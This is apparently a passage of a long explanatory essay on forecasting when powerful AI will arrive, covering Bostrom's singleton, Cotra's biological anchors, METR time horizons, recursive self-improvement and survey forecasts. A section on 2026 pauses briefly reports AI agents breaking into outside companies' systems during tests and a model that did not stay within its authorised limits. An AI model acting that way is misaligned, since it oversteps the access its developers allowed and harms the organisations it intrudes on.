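A preference for human-like minds could also affect which minds are built. Brooks, whose colleagues refused to build a three-armed robot, explained that people infer what a robot can do from its appearance and are upset when it can't do it. Wilczek thinks familiarity may remove this barrier. The psychologist Alison Gopnik mentioned studies in which children did not share adults' unease about robots that look almost human. Wilczek also expects robots that work closely with people to look as human as possible. But that preference would mainly shape companions and carers, because few customers care whether the mind that designs their computer chips is human-like.

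Wilczek expects people with technological enhancements to coexist for decades with independent machines and intelligent networks. He thinks this would give everyone time to learn from experience and work out how to treat one another. He calls it misguided to think that anyone could simply program morality into a machine.

But artificial minds could still prevail after decades of coexistence. For coexistence to last, ordinary human minds would need some protection, or something they could do at least as well as artificial minds. Hendrycks considers whether AI systems might keep people involved for variety, since mixed groups often make better decisions. He thinks this would work only at first, and compares it to trying to improve a jury of adults by adding toddlers.

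Bostrom's preferred protection is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforces. It could tax the most ruthlessly efficient minds and subsidise minds that enjoy art and friendship. If a single country did this, its rivals would outgrow it and selection would continue among countries, but a singleton has no rivals. It could decide which kinds of artificial minds flourish without having to keep them all out of power.

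### Do the pauses of 2026 change the destination?

Events in 2026 gave some evidence of how much restraint is possible under competition. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* in September that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

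In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for wider restraint on 12 September in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that OpenAI promised to match it. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

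Governments have not coordinated to limit AI development. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. He and six technology companies then signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, but they did not agree to a joint limit on development.

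These events partly support Bostrom's view that local restraint does not last. Companies did stop work when their own systems alarmed them, at some disadvantage to themselves, so competition does not fully determine what they do. But they stopped to add safeguards and then continue. In February, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

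A pause of a few weeks, or even a few decades, only delays the outcome if development then continues as before. To change the outcome, restraint would have to hold year after year. If the chance of someone breaking it were 1 per cent a year, restraint would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If enforcement improved, so that the yearly chance of failure started at 1 per cent and halved every ten years, restraint would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

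A shorter delay could still change the outcome by affecting which artificial minds people build. Time spent on safeguards might produce minds with better motives, or leave people with more control over them. Rees's prediction of a world of silicon minds might still come true, but life in that world could be very different.

### Would it be good if they prevailed?

None of these arguments shows that the outcome would be good. Bostrom warns against thinking that fitter minds deserve to inherit the world. If a plague killed every mammal, he writes, its germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that a good result. Past progress is also poor evidence that evolution leads somewhere desirable. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of planets, anyone able to think about the question would live on one of the rest and see a long record of progress.

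Bostrom describes two ways in which a world full of brilliant minds could go badly. In one, rented modules do everything well but none is conscious, so there is great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. In the other, the minds are conscious but spend all their time on dull work, because those that paused for jokes or music lost the competition. Bostrom cares whether the minds are conscious and whether their lives contain anything worth having, not whether they run on neurons or silicon.

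Dick's principle easily turns from a forecast into advice, since he writes that a society that fails to increase its intelligence does so "at its own peril". A government that believes its rivals will build powerful minds whatever it does has a reason to hurry, and its hurry gives its rivals the same reason. The prediction could come true partly because people believed it, even if most of them would have preferred another outcome.

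## Why is their arrival hard to date?

Forecasters who name a year for the arrival of powerful artificial minds may have different events in mind, and even a single event can be defined in several ways. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a level at which machines outperform people on most tasks. A system that could do 90 per cent of the tasks in every job would qualify, though every occupation would still need people. A system that could do every task in 90 per cent of jobs would also qualify, and most occupations would then need no people.

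Others define the target by its effects. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tries to date "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system might do that by automating scientific research, even if it could not do other jobs, such as nursing. On a lenient definition, the date may already have passed. In his introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Noah Smith calls AI already superhuman in many respects.

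### From a brain to a date

Even if everyone agreed on the target, nobody would know how much computing power it requires. Cotra starts with estimates of the brain's computing rate and uses biological comparisons, which she calls anchors, to estimate how much computation training a transformative system would take.

Cotra's lowest anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP. Her highest is the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons evolved, about 10^41 FLOP. A third anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The other three assume a neural network that computes about as much per second as a brain, then use trends in machine learning to estimate the computation needed to train it. They differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Cotra gave these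 three a combined weight of 65 per cent and all six anchors 90 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

To get from a requirement to a date, Cotra projects three trends: how much developers will spend on training (S), how many FLOP a dollar buys (H), and how efficient algorithms become compared with those of 2020 (A). If training would take R FLOP with 2020 algorithms, it becomes affordable when

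S × H × A ≥ R

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three doubles every two and a half years. Their product grows eightfold in that time, or tenfold every 2.8 years, so each order of magnitude in R moves the date by 2.8 years. Carlsmith's main range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, which moves the date by 11 years. The lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, which moves it by 47 years.

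Cotra's weighted result was a 10 per cent chance that someone could afford the training by 2031, and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. It did not estimate when someone would know how to do it. Epoch AI explains that the framework treats computing power as the main bottleneck, which gives forecasters something concrete to measure.

*Biological Anchors* recounts that Yudkowsky rejects the whole method and expects AI sooner than Cotra did. He argues that the computation required depends on what researchers know about designing minds, and that biology can't be used to predict when they will know it. Evolution found the brain by blind search, engineers search differently, and nobody knows how to use the computation evolution needed to estimate how much engineers will need. The production-planning benchmark from earlier shows how large the error could be. Someone in 1988 who knew exactly how much computation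 the problem took would have overestimated the requirement for 2003 by a factor of about 43,000 unless they foresaw the better algorithms.

Cotra allows for better algorithms, but only as a smooth trend. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a defence of her report, accepts most of the criticisms its author has heard but argues that the method is still useful for setting rough limits. For example, if blind evolution needed 10^41 FLOP, deliberate engineering probably needs less. That limit is uncertain too, because the figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals evolved.

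*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review, finds that many of Cotra's assumptions held up well but that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". The reviewer thinks her date is too late, even though she was largely right about what drives progress.

### Can anyone schedule a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general case against such forecasts in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. We cannot know today, he reasoned, what we will only find out tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this point with the wheel. Anyone in the Stone Age who predicted its invention would have had to explain what a wheel was, and would have invented it by doing so.

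This rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not predicting that someone will make one. Many mathematicians expected a proof of Fermat's last theorem, a claim about whole numbers that dates from around 1637, without knowing how the proof would go or when it would come. Andrew Wiles completed it only in 1994. Popper himself accepted predictions, such as those economists make, of what will happen under stated conditions.

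The combined effect of many discoveries can also be fairly regular. An insurer can similarly forecast how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the computation needed to match the early language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

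Averages of this kind are reliable only while progress comes from many small steps. If the goal depends on one idea that nobody has had, the averages won't show it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn as much from a few examples as people do. If so, Popper's argument applies fully to predicting when someone will find them.

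### Money, chips and permission

Some possible causes of delay are financial. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI companies pay for this computation largely with outside investment, so if investors lost confidence, progress could slow before any technical obstacle slowed it.

Spending cannot keep growing so quickly. A bill of $1 billion that tripled every year would reach $59 trillion after ten years, about half of what the world economy produces in a year. If spending stopped growing in the illustration above, each order of magnitude would take 4.2 years instead of 2.8, and a target six orders of magnitude away would take 25 years instead of 17.

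Chips also need buildings and electricity. Local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments could impose much longer delays than the companies' own pauses that year, or could subsidise the race. Forecasting when powerful minds will arrive therefore requires predicting elections and stock markets as well as research.

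### Seven doublings or seventeen?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress without estimating how much computation a mind needs. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. "Length" means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the AI takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and run each AI system six times on each task. They then fit a curve of the form

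p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes to do the task, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

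If a powerful mind must be able to complete a project that takes a person a work-year of 2,000 hours, that is 125 times longer than 16 hours, or about seven doublings. Seven doublings take 1.7 years at 89 days each, or about four years at 207 days each, which is close to the older trend. A project of a hundred work-years would require between six and seven more doublings.

Requiring a higher success rate adds more doublings. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a gap of almost 11 times, or 3.4 doublings. The table is based on the assumption that later models have the same gap.

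| Standard | Doublings from 16 hours | Years at 89 days each | Years at 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year, 50% success | 7.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| One work-year, 80% success | 10.4 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| A hundred work-years, 50% success | 13.6 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| A hundred work-years, 80% success | 17.0 | 4.1 | 9.7 |

So the same measurement in May 2026 supports dates from early 2028 to the beginning of 2036, and every date in the table assumes that the trend won't change. The standard could also be stricter. For Opus 4.5, b is about 0.58, and the fitted curve would put the 99 per cent horizon at roughly seven seconds. That estimate is too far from the data to trust, and METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

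A system with a horizon of 2,000 hours on METR's tests might also be unable to do a year of somebody's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to specify, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. The people it timed were skilled but new to each task, so an experienced employee would often be faster. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of paid work. If the horizon for one kind of work is a thousand times shorter, it is ten doublings behind, which adds 2.4 years at the faster rate and 5.7 at the slower.

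A system with a 50 per cent success rate may still fail some tasks on every attempt. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so more attempts would help only with that last group.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It doesn't say why, but its method suggests a reason. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, researchers need many tasks near that length, including some that the system fails. When a system succeeds at nearly everything, the result depends on a few very long tasks. This was already a problem for Opus 4.5. Its estimate had an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on work-year projects would take a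 year, so the measure becomes slower and more expensive to extend as systems improve.

### When AI speeds up AI research

All the dates in the table assume a constant doubling time, which AI may change by helping to build its successors. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. But whether one would follow depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

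The simplest version of the models used by Cunningham and colleagues has one equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and hold the number of researchers and chips fixed. Then

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the speed of improvement, and k reflects the amount of research. The parameter r is higher if better AI greatly helps research, and lower if each discovery makes the next one harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(r − 1). If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without extra people or chips. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and the acceleration fades. In either case, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

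| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |

At r = 1.2, the equation even fits infinitely many doublings into 7.7 years. No real system could do that, so r would eventually have to fall. Research might run short of data or of computing power for experiments. Transformer points out that AI can make its own training data most easily in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only part of the process. If two training steps use equal resources and AI cuts one step's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's formula.

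To estimate whether r is above 1, they multiply three links. More research effort raises efficiency, more efficiency raises the ability of AI, and more able AI adds to research effort. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the first link at 1. For the second they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes this link 6.5. If e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point, the loop sustains itself when

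1 × 6.5 × e > 1

so e has to exceed about 0.15, or 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained 16 points. Since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4, that is 9 per cent per point, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect e to be rising.

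Naam is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam adds that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but soon stops helping with harder ones. Eth and Davidson (2025) were more inclined to expect acceleration, and concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automated AI research. Two members of Cunningham's group, writing for METR (2026), do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

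### Has the pace already changed?

The evidence from 2026 conflicts, partly because people measured different things. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models trained to reason step by step. That could be a single improvement in method rather than AI speeding up its own development. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. However, Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and the company had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

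On 5 November METR published an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had recently published because METR included unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

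METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true speed-up. Ten years of work at the old pace would take almost eight years at the low end and just over three at the high end. The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae also reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know by how much.

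Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, that doubling would exceed the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher. But METR considers the answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought in informal polls, and individual gains don't measure the gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

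Readers drew very different conclusions from the November report. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it might cross it imminently. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* objected to the missing data and pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the change, but a company whose costs rise faster than its results may not be able to keep up the pace.

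A doubled pace would not show that r is above 1, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point more generally, using a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics. When that number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. AI development could cross that line before anyone noticed an acceleration, and progress could also be fast without crossing it. METR's finding is therefore compatible with both Cunningham's estimate and Naam's doubts about a runaway loop. It does conflict with Naam's view in September that there was no sign yet of acceleration.

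### When is an end state easier to predict than a date?

If research continues and there is no ceiling, A in the growth equation eventually passes any level for all three values of r. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 20 years in one case and less than six in another. Someone who knew only that r was between 0.8 and 1.2 could be sure that the improvement would come but would have very little idea when.

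Chance can have the same effect. Suppose the decisive discovery has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. The median date is then 34 years away, with a 90 per cent chance that the discovery comes between two and a half and 148 years from now. Yet the chance that it comes within 500 years is 99.996 per cent. Dating the end state is harder than predicting it, because only one of many routes has to succeed eventually, but the date depends on which route succeeds and how fast.

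This reasoning fails if something can permanently prevent the discovery. Suppose that each year also brings a 1 per cent chance of human extinction or a permanent, effective ban. The discovery then has only about a two-thirds chance of happening, however long the search continues. The reasoning also fails if the discovery is impossible for a reason nobody has noticed.

Even if a technology can be built, it may not be worth building. In the 1960s many aircraft makers expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel. Concorde proved that such aircraft could carry passengers, but it was noisy and expensive to run. The makers had misjudged what airlines would buy, and no supersonic airliner replaced Concorde when it retired in 2003.

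Some traits of the most powerful minds also depend on how they are developed. If these minds arrive within five years, they will probably descend from language models trained on human writing by a few companies. If they take two centuries, they might descend from brain emulations or from something nobody has thought of. Their materials and speed may be much the same either way, since physics limits both, but their motives may differ. We therefore can't predict what they will want with more confidence than we can predict when and how they will arrive.

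## How have dated predictions fared, and what do forecasters say now?

People have predicted dates for machine intelligence since the first computers, and many of those dates have passed. Most forecasters named a single event, but Moravec's *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) predicted four successive generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about ten years. The table shows how some of the best-known forecasts stood in November 2026.

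| Forecaster | Event predicted | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | After five minutes, a questioner "will not have more than 70 per cent. chance" of identifying the computer | About 2000 | Failed, but met about 25 years late |
| Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, 1958 | A computer becomes world chess champion | 1968 | Failed, but met in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines capable of "doing any work a man can do" | 1985 | Failed |
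| I. J. Good, 1965 | "More probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine exists | 2000 | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | "The technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | Failed on the natural reading |
| Moravec, 1995 | Robots with "the general competence of human beings" | 2030–2040 | Partly met: hardware early, robots late |
| Bostrom, 1998 | A case for superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century" | 2033 | Partly met: hardware on time, the rest open |
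| Ray Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer passes a strict Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Rees, undated | Inorganic intelligence overtakes humans | Perhaps "one or two more centuries" | Open |
| Wilczek, 2019 | AI outstrips human intelligence | "Decades, if not centuries" | Open |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Apparently met in 2026, with human help |

Turing was right about the hardware. He expected the computer to need about a billion bits of memory, or 125 megabytes, and an ordinary desktop machine had roughly that much by 2000. The programs took much longer. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people talk for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character. The questioners picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. Yet GPT-4.5 was far from able to do every kind of work a person can, so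 passing Turing's test meant less than many people had expected.

Vinge's prediction has some leeway because he predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence, not the intelligence itself, and also wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on his forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Under the bet's rules, each judge spends two hours with each candidate, which makes the test much harder than Turing's.

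### Good on hardware, poor on ability

Bostrom calculated when the fastest supercomputer would match a brain. He expected it to reach 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by 2005, and the Summit supercomputer passed the higher one in 2018, so both predictions were right.

He did worse on software. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012 for engineers to copy them. He also thought that backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, did not scale well. Developers now train the largest models with it, and they did not wait for neuroscience to do so. In a 2008 postscript, however, Bostrom explained that he had only outlined a case, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent.

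Moravec's timetable went wrong in a similar way. He expected his last generation of robots, due between 2030 and 2040, to need about 3 × 10^13 instructions a second, and a $699 graphics card could do about that many operations a second in 2020. But he also expected his first generation to be cleaning houses, assembling other robots and cooking particular gourmet meals by 2010, when home robots mostly vacuumed floors. The second generation, due by 2020, was supposed to learn from being told "good!" or "bad!" and be put to work everywhere, but such robots were not in wide use by then.

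### Forecasts that were too slow

More recent forecasters have often underestimated AI progress instead. In 2022 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently within months. In August 2025 its author made a similar mistake, forecasting that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. GPT-6 Astra had saturated the test by September 2026.

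VentureBeat reported that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. Three years after the survey, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. The second forecast was off by 24 years, a large error even allowing for Alpöge's part in the proof.

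Wilczek's forecast is still open, but his reason for it looks weaker. He said in 2019 that "the engineering substrate just isn't there", because chips lacked the brain's dense connections and could not grow. Chips still have both limits, yet AI has advanced. Rees's forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong. He wrote that the wait "may be" only one or two centuries, so an arrival in 2030 would hardly contradict him, and nobody alive today is likely to see the deadline pass.

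### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Famous forecasts are a poor sample because people tend to repeat the embarrassing ones. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They took a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, and selected the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each date to a single year, generally using the midpoint when someone had given a range, and measured how many years after the prediction it fell.

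More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which fits the old joke that it is always twenty years away. A prediction at that range can interest an audience, and nobody will soon hold the forecaster to it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict human-level AI will arrive just in time for them to live to see it, and found no support for it.

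Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, it found that futurists and people working specifically on human-level AI gave similarly early dates. Other AI researchers gave later dates, and people outside these groups gave the latest.

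This correction doesn't show that the optimists knew more. The field may attract people who already think human-level AI is close, since that belief gives them a reason to work on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same problem with current surveys.

### Would anyone recognise the moment?

Predicted dates are unreliable, and Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will be no clear sign that powerful AI is close either. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it.

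Yudkowsky argued that each student took the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm solves this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected AI to have no equivalent, because researchers will always be able to point to things that current systems do badly, and because a problem that nobody knows how to solve feels distant even when the solution is close.

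One of his examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903. Another is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Fermi supervised the first such reaction three years later.

Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, but experts have rightly called many other technologies distant. His examples show that a feeling of distance is weak evidence. They do not show that AI is near, and he did not claim that they did. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that people often act on dangers without any alarm, as many have on climate change. She also thought that surveys and warnings from respected people could gradually have much of the same effect as an alarm.

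Many people moved their predicted dates after reading METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi complained that they should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace and nobody should have needed METR to confirm it. Independent confirmation was worth something, but his complaint suggests that the report also made an early date easier to state publicly.

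Experts can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether AGI exists. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, before METR's report, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. About 22 per cent thought that AGI already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, yet 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by eight to ten points. Even so, Yudkowsky seems right that there will be no single moment when everyone notices that AGI has arrived.

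### One survey, two dates

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 people who had published in leading journals and conferences answered questions in October 2023. Two of these questions sound almost the same, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out:

- High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
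- Full automation of labour is possible when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. Both forecasts concern what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same.

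Nobody has fully explained why the two wordings drew such different answers. Respondents who were asked about occupations first considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated, and that may have made the difficulties more vivid. "Every task" is easier to imagine as a list of tests. Whatever the cause, the change of wording moved the answer by a lifetime, so many respondents cannot have had a settled date in mind.

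Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance after a fixed number of years. The second question tends to produce later dates.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts combine the answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's few points and then merging the curves, and that both steps depend on judgement. If three researchers put the chance of some event by 2040 at 90, 20 and 10 per cent, for example, the mean is 40 per cent and the median is 20 per cent, and a headline could correctly report either.

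### The edition published in 2026

A fourth edition appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) compares its results with the earlier ones:

| Survey year | 50% chance that machines can do every task | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

If researchers had kept saying "45 years", their 2024 answer would have been 2069. Instead, the date moved 19 years closer, so these surveys do not fit the joke that AI is always the same number of years away. But their forecast is now as far off as the cluster of predictions that Armstrong and Sotala found.

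The gap between the two questions remained. Respondents expected full automation of occupations in 2098, 56 years after they expected machines to be able to do every task. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the final sample of 1,580 probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Although the edition is new, the answers date from December 2024, before the next two years of progress in mathematics and programming.

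An older survey makes the trend look less dramatic. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report answers they collected in 2012 and 2013. Their respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, a range that includes the 2024 median. But Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than doing every task.

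### What are the current forecasts?

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the views of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Under its definition, a system is AGI only if most of the panel agrees that it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

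To count as the "first general AI system" on the forecasting site Metaculus, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car when given suitable robot hands. The tests for a "weakly general" system are easier and don't require a robot.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts the automation of AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count a superhuman AI researcher as achieved when an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a more modest milestone, the automation of AI research projects that take people months.

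| Forecast | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi, November 2026 | The same | Slightly under 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments slow down |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, September 2026 | AI does months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue |
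| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | AI better than people at almost all cognitive tasks | Over 50% by 2035 | No major pause |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, by agreement of the panel | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
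| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

Leaders of AI companies usually give dates without definitions. 80,000 Hours quotes Amodei as saying in January 2026 that, if the exponential continued, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI was better than people at essentially everything. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in June that AGI was "only a few years out now". Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that we were already "in the singularity", which isn't a forecast anyone can check. All three know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but they also have a conflict of interest because they need to impress investors and recruits.

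### Which dates can be compared?

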